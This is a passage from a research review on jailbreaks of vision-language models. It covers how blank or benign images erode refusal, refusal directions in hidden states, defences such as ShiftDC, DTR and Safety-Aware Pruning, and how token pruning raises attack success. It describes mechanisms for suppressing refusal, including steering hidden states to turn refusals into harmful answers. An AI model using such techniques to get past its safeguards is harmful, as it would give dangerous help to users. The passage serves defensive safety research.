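In real models, $r$ may mix refusal with subject matter, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. *Minionese* (2026) cites work that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and found that jailbreaks suppressed refusal even when the model still recognised the request as harmful. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites studies that found several refusal directions, and others in which directions found by classifiers did not affect behaviour. A change in the score therefore only suggests what the model will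 do, so researchers still need to check its answers.

### How much an image moves the model

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, ACL 2025) measures how images affect a model's responses when the request does not need them. The test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 dangerous requests with harmless pictures. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an unsafe answer.

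| Input | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91% |
| Request and a caption of the picture | 5.52% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.87% |
| Request and the picture with noise added | 57.21% |
| Request and the original picture | 61.53% |

A blank image accounts for more than nine tenths of the increase, so most of the effect cannot come from anything the pictures show.

The researchers then corrected the last token's hidden state in every layer:

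$$h^{*} = h_{\text{image}} + (h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $h_{\text{image}}$ is the state with the original picture, $h_{\text{text}}$ the state without any picture, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ the state with a meaningless picture. Unsafe answers fell from 61.53% to 3.15%. But VLSafe's requests make sense without the pictures, so a method that ignored the image would also do well. If the user's picture is blank, the formula returns the text-only state and so ignores the image.

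The paper reports only small losses on two utility benchmarks, such as a fall from 68.03% to 66.14% on science questions. Wei, Li and colleagues later tested the correction in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) and found that it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 15.3. It also reduced the success rate of one set of attacks only slightly, from 77.3% to 73.8%. They were promoting a competing defence, but the gap between the two papers' results is too large to ignore.

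ShiftDC, described in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025), removes less. It compares each image with a written caption of it and subtracts only the part of the difference that lies along the line between harmful and harmless text prompts, as in the two-number example. On FigStep, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, while the model's MM-Vet score hardly changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

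They also found that the image moved harmful requests much more directly towards the harmless side when the model answered than when it refused. The cosine similarity between the image's shift and the harmless direction was above 0.7 for answered requests and below 0.2 for refused ones. This is a correlation, since the two groups contained different requests. ShiftDC did worse in Wei and colleagues' tests too, lowering attack success from 77.3% to 67.2% on the same set of attacks.

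### Does the model fail to see the danger, or fail to refuse?

Zou and colleagues conclude that images make harmful requests look safe to the model. A simple classifier using LLaVA's middle-layer hidden states could distinguish safe from unsafe inputs with about 90% accuracy when the inputs were text only, but only about 65% when they included images.

Wei and colleagues object that many such tests move the dangerous words from the text into the image, where the model may miss the danger because the image is hard to interpret. They kept the dangerous words in the text and found three separate groups of hidden states: harmless requests, dangerous requests that the model refused, and dangerous requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, so the model seemed to recognise the danger without refusing.

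To separate refusal from recognition, they calculated the direction from dangerous requests the model refused to dangerous requests it answered. Pushing hidden states along this direction turned 67.7% to 80.1% of refusals into harmful answers. Removing the shift the image caused along it cut attack success from 84.9% to 12.4% on one test and lowered the MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 31.6. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the positions of the groups, because they changed what the model did.

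A model that complies can also show signs of refusal in its hidden states. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to the last token's hidden states and measured how strongly the results favoured words such as "sorry". This signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks that included generated pictures.

HiddenDetect uses the signal to flag dangerous inputs. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, a harmful input from MM-SafetyBench had a 99.7% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. For FigStep's images of text, the chance was 84.6%. But the harmless examples came from MM-Vet, so differences in how the benchmarks phrase their questions may have raised these figures. HiddenDetect's word list includes "illegal" and "dangerous", so a high score can mean that the model has recognised harm but isn't about to refuse. The method also gives one score for the whole input,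 so it doesn't show which visual tokens are responsible.

### Some models refuse more with an image

Adding an image can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, added a blank image to harmful and harmless requests in 22 settings of 17 open models. The models became stricter in ten settings and looser in seven, with no clear change in the other five. One retrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 61.8% of harmful requests without an image and 29.3% with one. Another version, whose training included safety examples with images, refused 87.2% without an image and 95.4% with one.

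The effect depends on the visual tokens. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the blank image, the looser LLaVA's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 29.2% to 55.0%, close to its text-only rate of 61.1% in that test. A defence that weakens visual tokens could therefore restore refusal.

However, removing a few of the visual tokens may not be enough. In a version of GLM-4.6V-Flash that reasons before answering, a blank image of 254 tokens moved the refusal threshold by −0.52, and one of 4,017 tokens moved it by −0.54. This suggests that a defence could delete most of the tokens in a large blank image and barely reduce the shift, although the evidence is indirect because a small image is not quite the same as a large one with tokens missing. The part of the shift that comes from having any image at all seems to be spread redundantly over the tokens, so a search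 for a few responsible tokens can succeed only for the part that depends on the particular picture.

### How DTR chooses its weights

DTR, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026 under the title *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1. It then looks for weights that move the last token's hidden state towards refusal without changing it too much:

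$$\min_{w \in [0,1]^n} \; -f(x_w)\cdot \hat r \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - f(x_w) \rVert$$

Here $n$ is the number of visual tokens, $f(x)$ is the last token's hidden state for the original input, and $f(x_w)$ is the state after scaling the visual tokens by their weights $w$. The first term rewards a higher refusal score. The second penalises any large change in the state, so that harmless questions still get normal answers. The default $\lambda$ is 0.1. (The paper subtracts the two averages in the opposite order, so its first term has a plus sign.)

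Jiang and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts. For each new input, DTR starts with every weight at 1. It then adjusts the weights four times, each time working out how a small change in each weight would affect the objective, and keeps every weight between 0 and 1. It deletes the tokens with the lowest weights, and the model answers from the rest. Deleting about 20% of the tokens gave a good balance between speed and utility.

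Unlike ShiftDC, this method needs no caption. It assumes that the refusal score can rise further for an image used in a jailbreak than for a harmless input. The score did rise much further for 100 jailbreaks from HADES, a set of dangerous requests with matching images, than for 100 questions from MM-Vet.

However, DTR's published settings imply that the token weights hardly change. DTR uses AdamW, an optimisation method that moves each weight by at most about the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and four steps, no weight could fall below about 0.96. In the reported tests, deleting anywhere from 0% to 50% of the tokens also made little difference to safety. If the settings are complete, most of the protection must come from many tiny reductions that all push the model the same way. This is closer to an attacker's computed pixel changes, used in reverse, than to removing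 a few harmful tokens.

Two further results fit this reading. On HADES, the attack success rate was 22.0% with a learning rate of 0.5, which would let weights reach zero, and 15.9% with a rate of 0.01. Utility also hardly depended on the term meant to protect it. The average over MM-Vet's six capabilities was 38.3 without that term and 38.5 with the default, compared with 39.7 for the undefended model.

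### Results on three sets of attacks

The table shows attack success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. HADES combines generated pictures with writing and computed pixel changes.

| Test | No defence | AdaShield | ShiftDC | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, picture | 41.7 | 5.2 | 18.1 | 4.7 |
| HADES, picture and pixel changes | 75.3 | 1.6 | 61.3 | 2.4 |
| HADES, picture, writing and pixel changes | 80.8 | 10.3 | 32.4 | 9.1 |
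| MM-SafetyBench, picture | 71.3 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, writing | 75.5 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and writing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| JailBreakV, stylised image | 61.7 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 6.4 |
| JailBreakV, noise | 56.5 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| JailBreakV, natural photograph | 55.3 | 8.5 | 27.7 | 6.4 |
| JailBreakV, blank image | 47.3 | 9.1 | 29.1 | 7.3 |

DTR reduces every kind of attack, including those with computed pixel changes, which SafePTR's tests left out. But AdaShield's safety prompt, which does not change the visual tokens, does almost as well on most rows and slightly better on one. DTR's main advantage over AdaShield is utility.

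Jiang and colleagues attribute the 47.3% in the last row to a shift caused by the blank image. Their table doesn't establish this, because it has no result for the same requests without an image, and JailBreakV's text attacks already worked on language models. The VLSafe comparison is better evidence that a blank image can cause harmful answers. As with SafePTR, the improvement on blank images, to 7.3% here, cannot come from removing dangerous visual content.

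The results below show utility on MM-Vet, by capability, for a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, a text model with stronger safety training than Vicuna. CoCA is a defence that adjusts the model's scores for possible next words.

| Capability | No defence | CoCA | AdaShield | ShiftDC | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 33.4 | 17.4 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.2 | 16.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
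| Spatial awareness | 36.8 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 39.1 |
| Recognition | 50.3 | 28.7 | 36.2 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| Knowledge | 43.5 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Language generation | 45.0 | 26.5 | 34.4 | 44.0 | 44.4 |

DTR keeps recognition intact but loses 2.8 points on reading and 5.4 on arithmetic. The researchers call these losses negligible. The scores in DTR's column exactly match their later results for $\lambda$ = 1, although the stated default is 0.1. At 0.1, the arithmetic score was 27.7, a loss of only 1.5 points.

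The supplement adds a test on VLGuard, a set of safety questions about images. All the requests were harmful, but 977 came with safe images. The researchers counted both the answers that GPT-4o judged harmful and the answers without any refusal phrase.

| Input | Measure | No defence | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image | Harmful answers | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe image | No refusal | 77.6% | 25.5% |
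| Safe image | Harmful answers | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Safe image | No refusal | 66.5% | 7.4% |

With safe images, DTR made the model refuse far more often, but harmful answers fell by only 1.6 points because the answers it gave when it didn't refuse were already mostly harmless. So DTR mainly strengthens refusal, even when the image contains nothing dangerous. That is useful for harmful requests, but the test included no harmless ones, so it doesn't show whether DTR would make the model refuse those too.

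### The picture of a bomb

One example pairs the same picture of a bomb with two requests. When the request is harmful, DTR lowers the weights of many tokens, but the tokens showing the bomb keep high weights. When the request is harmless, nearly all the tokens keep high weights.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the high-weight tokens as the content that completes the harmful request, and the low-weight tokens as adversarial noise that weakens refusal. The first interpretation fits the heatmap, but the evidence doesn't establish the second. A low weight shows only that reducing the token raised the refusal score, which could also happen with an ordinary piece of background or with one of the tokens through which a blank image affects refusal.

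The heatmap is also a poor measure of how strong each token's effect is. AdamW largely evens out differences in gradient size, so after four steps a token with a slight but steady effect can have the same weight as one with a large effect. If the weights lie between 0.96 and 1, the colours also exaggerate small differences.

The researchers did test larger changes, ranking the tokens by weight and setting either the lowest or the highest 20% or 50% to zero. The model refused more often without the low-weight tokens, but without the high-weight tokens it often gave harmless answers instead of refusing. Both groups were the same size, so the difference must come from which tokens were missing. This is the best evidence that DTR's weights distinguish tokens with different roles.

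A comparison with uniform weights is less convincing. For a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building, setting every weight to 0.5 led the model to describe a fire extinguisher that wasn't there, which the researchers counted as a minor hallucination. DTR's description also mentioned a fire extinguisher, but they marked that description as accurate.

### Should a defence remove the bomb or keep it?

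Defences that detect dangerous content would remove the bomb's tokens, whereas DTR keeps them. Both approaches can prevent a harmful answer, because a model must understand a dangerous request to carry it out or to recognise that it should refuse.

Suppose someone shows the model the photograph of the workbench and asks how to use "the object on the left" against a neighbour. Removing the pistol's tokens hides the pistol from the model, so its answer may be useless to the attacker. Reducing the identity card's tokens leaves the pistol visible but removes a cue that may have made the request seem legitimate, so the model may refuse. The test with zeroed tokens shows the same two outcomes.

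This would also fit SafePTR's results, since attacks succeeded less often when the pruned tokens were restored.

The two approaches conflict when the text already names the pistol. Removing the pistol's tokens then takes away little that the attacker needs. Deleting them would make a harmful answer more likely if they help the model refuse, and less likely if they weaken refusal, in which case DTR would be wrong to keep them.

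Wei and colleagues found evidence against DTR's position. They kept the harmful request in the text and added different amounts of noise to the dangerous picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave more harmful answers when the picture was clearer. When they paired each request with five generated pictures, the pictures most closely related to the request also led to more harmful answers. So, in this model at least, visible danger seems to weaken refusal on balance.

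But noise over the whole picture obscures the setting as well as the dangerous object, and a more closely related picture may differ in both. The bomb could make the model more likely to refuse while the rest of the scene makes it less likely to. To test this, researchers could outline the dangerous object by hand and state the full request in the text. They could then replace either the object's tokens or an equal number of informative tokens from elsewhere in the picture, and compare how often the model refuses.

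## What happens to safety when background tokens are removed?

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that pruning an image's background tokens makes LLaVA-1.5-7B answer more harmful requests. Pruning the foreground tokens reduces the share it answers by only nine percentage points, and also lowers accuracy on harmless questions. Dangerous and useful content therefore seem to share many tokens. Wang and colleagues think pruning the background concentrates attention on dangerous content, but this explanation fits only part of the evidence.

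### Pruning for speed

Visual tokens usually far outnumber the words in a request, so researchers have developed many methods that discard some of them to save computation. Removing 75% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces their number from 576 to 144 and latency from 94 to 56 milliseconds, but these methods do not account for safety.

Wang and colleagues compared three families of methods. *Vision-centric* methods keep the tokens that stand out in the image, usually because other patches give them high attention weights. *Text-guided* methods keep the tokens most relevant to the user's words. *Query-based compression* blends all the visual tokens into a few new ones, using query vectors learned in training. LLaVA-MQT works this way (Hu, Dou and colleagues, 2024, *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*), and *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reduces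 the image to a single visual token.

The table gives average attack success over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV, and average utility over four benchmarks.

| Method | Family | Tokens removed | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random | | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| TRIM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| FitPrune | Text-guided | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
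| SparseVLM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| HiPrune | Vision-centric | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | Vision-centric | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | Vision-centric | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | Compression | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Compression | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six methods that prune by importance raised attack success by 6 to 9 points. Randomly pruning the same number of tokens left it almost unchanged, so the increase must depend on which tokens are removed. Wang and colleagues describe text-guided pruning as the most harmful family, but its average is only about one point above that of vision-centric pruning, and FasterVLM, a vision-centric method, has the highest figure.

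Average utility hardly fell, but an average can hide large losses on some questions. *Disagree to Prune* (2026) found that when a method ranks tokens well, the damage from pruning is concentrated in a few questions.

The researchers seem to have tested the unpruned model on the full sets and the pruned ones on samples, which slightly weakens the comparison. Every pruned result is a whole multiple of 1/504 on MM-SafetyBench and of 1/280 on JailBreakV, but the unpruned results are not. With 504 pairs, a success rate has a margin of error of about four points. The MM-SafetyBench sample was probably representative, since randomly pruning half the tokens gave 60.1% on it, close to the unpruned model's 59.4%.

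### Removing one region at a time

For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues removed either the foreground or the background of each picture. They measured attack success on MM-SafetyBench and accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures.

| Removed | Attack success | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4% | 69.6% |
| Foreground | 50.0% | 65.3% |
| Background | 65.9% | 69.5% |

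Removing the foreground tokens lowered both attack success and accuracy, while removing the background tokens preserved accuracy but raised attack success. If harmful content had its own tokens, removing the right region would have lowered attack success without affecting accuracy, and neither removal did. Wang and colleagues point out that an image jailbreak is a case of following visual instructions. To comply with a dangerous request in a picture, the model has to recognise what the picture shows, using the same salient regions it relies on to answer a harmless question.

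However, the two columns come from different sets of images. The experiment shows that salient tokens matter for dangerous requests about one set and for science questions about the other. It doesn't show that any single token carries both kinds of content, although Fan and colleagues' tiny drawings make it plausible that some tokens do.

ScienceQA also understates the damage from losing the foreground, because many of its questions hardly require the picture. Hu and colleagues' model can run with any number of visual tokens up to 256. When they cut the number from 256 to two, its ScienceQA accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 65.0%, while its MM-Vet score fell from 29.8 to 19.5. A four-point drop on ScienceQA could therefore mean that a model has lost most of the visual information.

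The background result may come from the TRIM experiment, since its two figures, 65.87% and 69.46%, are identical to those Wang and colleagues report for TRIM. They don't explain how they separated the regions, so "background" may mean the tokens that TRIM discards, those least related to the user's words. If someone asks about the pistol in the photograph of the workbench, those tokens could cover the identity card as well as the wall.

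### What survives random deletion

Wang and colleagues also deleted increasing shares of the visual tokens at random and measured attack success on MM-SafetyBench.

| Tokens deleted | Tokens left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 576 | 59.4% |
| 50% | 288 | 60.1% |
| 70% | 173 | 58.3% |
| 80% | 115 | 55.6% |
| 90% | 58 | 52.2% |
| 95% | 29 | 43.7% |
| 99% | 6 | 34.9% |

They use these results to argue that losing tokens does not in itself make the model less safe. The results also suggest that harm does not sit in a few particular tokens. If an attack needed four particular tokens, all four would survive 90% deletion only once in 10,000 tries, yet most attacks still worked.

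Part of the reason is that many harmful answers hardly depend on the image. With six tokens left, the model still gave harmful answers 34.9% of the time. If that is roughly the rate without a usable picture, the image accounts for the other 24.5 points. About 70% of that effect remained after 90% of the tokens were deleted. To produce this result, each picture would need about 12 tokens that were each enough for the attack on their own.

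This estimate is rough, because the image encoder spreads information between patches and six tokens may still convey something. But it counts against the idea that a handful of indispensable tokens carry the harm in these pictures. It also makes the foreground result look more substantial, since removing the foreground lowered attack success by 9.4 points, nearly two fifths of the part that seems to depend on the image.

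### The attention ratio

Wang and colleagues think that background tokens draw attention away from dangerous content, and that pruning them makes the model less safe by sending this attention back to the remaining tokens.

For a text token with query vector $q$, let $k_j$ be the key of visual token $j$, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of malicious visual tokens and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of all others. Adding up the softmax terms in each set gives

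$$S = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \exp(q \cdot k_j), \qquad N = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{B}} \exp(q \cdot k_m)$$

Within the image, the malicious tokens' share of the attention is then

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Suppose the pistol's tokens contribute $S = 2$ and the rest of the workbench photograph contributes $N = 6$. The pistol receives $2/8$, or 25%, of the attention within the image. If a pruning method discards most of the wall and $N$ falls to 1, the pistol's share rises to $2/3$, or 67%, although its tokens have not changed. Randomly pruning three quarters of the tokens would, on average, shrink both sums by the same factor, to $S = 0.5$ and $N = 1.5$, and leave the share at 25%.

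The last step works only if $S$ is spread over many tokens. If a single token supplied all of it, random pruning would delete that token three times out of four. Stable attack success under random pruning therefore fits the theory only if the malicious content is spread out.

Wang and colleagues leave text tokens out of the ratio, arguing that including them would not change the conclusion. Including them would not change the direction of the effect, but it could greatly change its size. If the text tokens contribute $T$, the pistol's share of all attention is $S/(S+N+T)$. Pruning raises this share from 20% to 40% when $T = 2$, but only from 5% to 5.7% when $T = 32$.

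The later layers of LLaVA are closer to the second case. Zhang and colleagues found that over 80% of the attention in those layers goes to instruction tokens. Visual tokens receive much more attention in the early layers, so any amplification should be strongest there.

### Does concentrated attention cause the harm?

To measure how concentrated the attention is, Wang and colleagues used its entropy over the $K$ visual tokens that remain:

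$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is token $i$'s share of the attention within the image. The unpruned model had an entropy of 3.39, the same as attention spread evenly over about 30 tokens. Random pruning gave 3.20, equivalent to about 25 tokens, and the six importance-based methods gave between 2.21 and 2.79, equivalent to 9 to 16.

Lower entropy therefore went with higher attack success, but mostly because the six methods differ from the other two cases on both measures. Among the six, FasterVLM had the second-highest entropy and the highest attack success. Without HiPrune, the other five show almost no relationship between entropy and attack success.

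Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by directly changing how concentrated attention is. They divided the attention scores of the image tokens by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly among these tokens. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, for instance, the shares are 88% and 12% at $\tau = 1$, but 74% and 26% at $\tau = 1.9$.

They applied this to LLaVA with TRIM, which keeps the same tokens at every temperature. As the explanation predicts, lowering $\tau$ from 1.9 to its normal value of 1 reduced entropy from 2.8 to 2.3 and raised attack success from 58% to 65%.

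However, ScienceQA accuracy varied between 60% and 69%, which the paper calls relatively stable. TRIM scores 69.5% at the normal temperature, so the low values must come from runs at higher temperatures, which flatten attention. An accuracy of 60% is lower than the model's accuracy with the foreground removed. Some of the attacks may have failed at high temperatures because the model no longer understood the image.

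### Two models that were trained differently

The compression models are the hardest to reconcile with the theory that low attention entropy makes models unsafe. LLaVA-Mini's language model receives one visual token, so the entropy of its attention within the image is zero by definition. LLaVA-MQT used four visual tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed 1.39. Under the theory, these two models should be the most vulnerable, but they had the lowest attack success.

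Wang and colleagues argue that compression preserves a balanced distribution by blending malicious and harmless content, and they illustrate this with an attention map for LLaVA-Mini. They report no entropy for either model. Blending may well weaken dangerous content, but entropy measures a different mechanism.

The two models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in their training as well as in their number of visual tokens. Hu and colleagues trained a new compression module and retrained the language model with it. Zhang and colleagues trained everything except the image encoder. Any of this training could have changed how often the models refuse.

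LLaVA-Mini cuts the number of visual tokens by 99.8%, but it doesn't really remove that much of the image. Before compression, four additional layers let the text tokens take in information from all 576 visual tokens, and the language model receives these enriched text tokens together with the single visual one. Zhang and colleagues' public version of LLaVA-Mini also uses Llama 3.1, a newer language model than the Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues don't state which version they tested. If it was the public one, the language model alone could explain the difference in safety.

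For LLaVA-MQT, poor understanding is a likely explanation, since its MM-Vet score falls from 29.8 to 20.2 when it uses four visual tokens instead of 256. The same trained model can run with either number, so researchers could compare attack success at both without differences in training affecting the result.

### Newer models give mixed results

Wang and colleagues' main experiments all use LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gu and colleagues tested pruning meant to speed up newer models and found no consistent loss of safety. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused harmful requests, so a higher rate is safer. SafeBench is the FigStep question set under another name.

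| Pruning | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 8.5% | 33.7% |
| FastV | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.2% |
| PDrop | 4.5% | 20.2% | 38.6% |

Both methods discard the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the last text token. They nearly eliminated refusals on SafeBench but increased them on the other two sets. SafeBench's requests are written in the image, so refusals may have fallen because pruning made the dangerous requests harder to read.

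Gu and colleagues' results suggest that pruning can make refusals rarer or more frequent, depending also on the layer where it happens. Their unpruned model had a refusal rate of 19% on SafeBench. Pruning with FastV at its usual early layer lowered the rate to 0%, while pruning at layers 13 to 17 raised it to 29.5%. In both cases, FastV discarded the tokens that received little attention. Wang and colleagues would regard these tokens as a protective background, whereas Gu and colleagues regard them as poorly aligned inputs that disrupt the language model.

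Pruning methods that don't favour the foreground would be a good test of the background theory. Wu and colleagues distinguish pruning by importance from pruning for diversity, which discards near-duplicate tokens and should keep some from every part of the image. DART, a diversity method, lowered Qwen's refusal rate on SafeBench from 19% to 11% in Gu and colleagues' tests, although under the background theory, keeping some background should have protected the model. But DART also cut the score on a reading benchmark from 861 to 573 out of 1,000, so the result is hard to interpret.

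A simpler explanation for the LLaVA results is that pruning by importance helps the model understand the picture, and a model that rarely refuses will carry out more dangerous requests when it understands pictures better. TRIM raised LLaVA's score on MMBench, a general benchmark, from 64.6 to 66.9. Wu and colleagues raised LLaVA's MME score by 27.8% by deleting the least informative 75% of visual tokens at the tenth layer, although they used the correct answers to choose which tokens to delete.

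Researchers could separate the two explanations by sorting the unpruned model's safe answers into refusals and misunderstandings. If pruning mostly turns refusals into harmful answers, Wang and colleagues are probably right that it amplifies malicious content. If it mostly turns misunderstandings into harmful answers, it is more likely that pruning helps the model understand the input.

Background tokens may also offer no protection of their own. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that adding a blank image to a dangerous request made LLaVA-1.5-7B far more likely to answer it. At most, background tokens can dilute the effect of more dangerous ones.

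### Safety-Aware Pruning

Wang and colleagues built a defence on their theory, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), which works on top of an existing pruning method. With 144 tokens kept, it has three steps:

1. SAP ranks the tokens that the pruning method kept by attention from the text times distance from a safety sentence, and takes the top ten as "malicious anchors".
2. SAP picks about 14 of the discarded tokens at random and swaps them for the kept tokens that the pruning method ranked lowest. The total stays at 144.
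3. As the model writes each word, SAP moves 60% of the attention on the anchors to the restored tokens, in equal parts.

If $A_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of anchors and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of restored tokens, the last step is

$$\hat A_i = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,A_i & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{A} \\[4pt] A_i + \dfrac{\lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} A_j}{|\mathcal{R}|} & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{R} \end{cases}$$

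with $\lambda = 0.6$. For example, if the ten anchors together receive 20% of the attention, SAP leaves them 8% and gives the restored tokens an extra 12%, or a little under 1% each. It doesn't delete the anchors. It also doesn't check that the restored tokens are harmless, and only assumes so because the pruning method had discarded them.

SAP reduced attack success with all five pruning methods on which the researchers tested it, to below the unpruned model's 54.0%.

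| Pruning method | Attack success without SAP | With SAP | Utility without SAP | With SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| HiPrune | 59.8% | 48.6% | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| PruMerge | 61.9% | 44.8% | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2% | 47.6% | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1% | 48.6% | 64.3 | 62.9 |

Average utility barely changed, but MM-Vet scores fell by 2.2 to 2.6 points with three of the five methods, equivalent to five or six questions. SAP added only 1.3 milliseconds to TRIM's latency. SAP repairs the damage from pruning but doesn't make LLaVA safe, since the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

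Most of the safety improvement comes from weakening the anchors. With TRIM, restoring discarded tokens alone lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. Moving attention away from the anchors lowered it to 53.6%, and the full method lowered it to 52.8%. The restored tokens mattered more for utility. When attention was moved without restoring tokens, TRIM's MMBench score fell from 66.9 to 63.2, but restoring them brought it to 67.3. If the missing background were the main cause of the harm, putting some of it back should have improved safety more, though the 14 restored tokens are only a small part of what TRIM had discarded.

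SAP worked best when it treated each attention head separately. When Wang and colleagues averaged over the heads, attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 67.3%, no better than without SAP. The same token may therefore matter for a harmful answer in one head but not in another, so it is harder to call the whole token malicious.

SAP doesn't compare the anchors with ten random tokens or with the ten that receive the most attention. It does test four versions of the safety sentence, and attack success stayed within three points of the default. But all four sentences were about safety, so the distance could still measure something else. Without these comparisons, SAP's results don't show that the anchors are malicious rather than just influential.

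### Ten anchors or thirty

Weakening more anchors made the model safer, but at a growing cost to ordinary questions. These results are for LLaVA with TRIM.

| Anchors | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | ScienceQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.9% | 62.2% | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 55.0% | 53.0% | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 52.8% | 47.8% | 69.6 | 67.3 |
| 20 | 52.2% | 43.4% | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| 30 | 47.4% | 42.8% | 65.3 | 59.0 |

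Increasing the number of anchors from ten to 30 lowered attack success by about five points on each test. This drop is larger than the full method's improvement over moving attention alone, though Wang and colleagues don't consider it meaningful. The MMBench score also fell by more than eight points, so the extra 20 tokens must include many that the model needs for harmless questions.

The SAP result is stronger evidence than the removal of whole regions that the same tokens can be both dangerous and useful, because SAP weakens only a small number of tokens that it selected as dangerous. The exception is that weakening the first ten of these anchors did not lower the MMBench score. But SAP chooses new anchors for every input, so the ten in a harmless MMBench picture may be attention sinks with little content, while those in a dangerous picture carry the request.

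### Adding the words of the request

Wang and colleagues then applied the same three steps to the text tokens. The table shows attack success for two of the pruning methods.

| Method | Test | Without SAP | SAP on visual tokens | SAP on visual and text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | MM-SafetyBench | 65.9% | 52.8% | 20.0% |
| | FigStep | 62.2% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
| | JailBreakV | 58.9% | 50.0% | 15.4% |
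| FasterVLM | MM-SafetyBench | 72.0% | 54.6% | 10.3% |
| | FigStep | 63.0% | 41.8% | 12.6% |
| | JailBreakV | 54.6% | 46.4% | 18.6% |

In the abstract, Wang and colleagues claim that SAP reduces attack success "by up to 62%". This figure is the drop from 72.0% to 10.3% on FasterVLM, so it is in percentage points. Applying SAP to visual tokens accounts for 17 of these points, and extending it to text tokens accounts for another 44. Wang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that SAP does not compromise utility, but they report no utility scores for the version that includes text.

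That omission matters because weakening the words of a request could stop the model from interpreting it correctly. In FigStep, the dangerous words are in the image and the text is only an instruction to fill in a list, so the text tokens contain nothing dangerous to suppress. Attack success nevertheless fell from 47.8% to 8.2% with TRIM. The model may have stopped following the instruction, and the judge used for FigStep would count an irrelevant answer as safe. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring irrelevant answers separately.

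### Nine points or fifty?

Removing the foreground lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench by only nine points. On the same model, SafePTR, which prunes tokens far from a safety instruction, lowered it from 52.3% to about 1%. Differences in method could explain much of this gap.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePTR on questions from six of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios, including illegal activity and fraud, while Wang and colleagues used all 13. The full set includes financial advice, where most of LLaVA's answers count as unsafe even without an image, so removing part of the image can't do much about those answers.

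The two teams also used different judges. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini with separate instructions for each scenario. On FigStep, however, both teams used all 500 questions and found almost the same attack success rate for undefended LLaVA, 51.0% and 51.6%. Neither the judge nor the choice of questions therefore explains why SafePTR lowered the rate to 1.6% while SAP on visual tokens left it between 35% and 48%, depending on the pruning method.

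The layer at which tokens are removed is a less convincing explanation. SafePTR hides tokens for only two layers, so removing the foreground throughout the model should take away more of the dangerous content, yet it had a much smaller effect. The layer could still matter if hiding tokens for two layers disrupts the computation that leads the model to comply.

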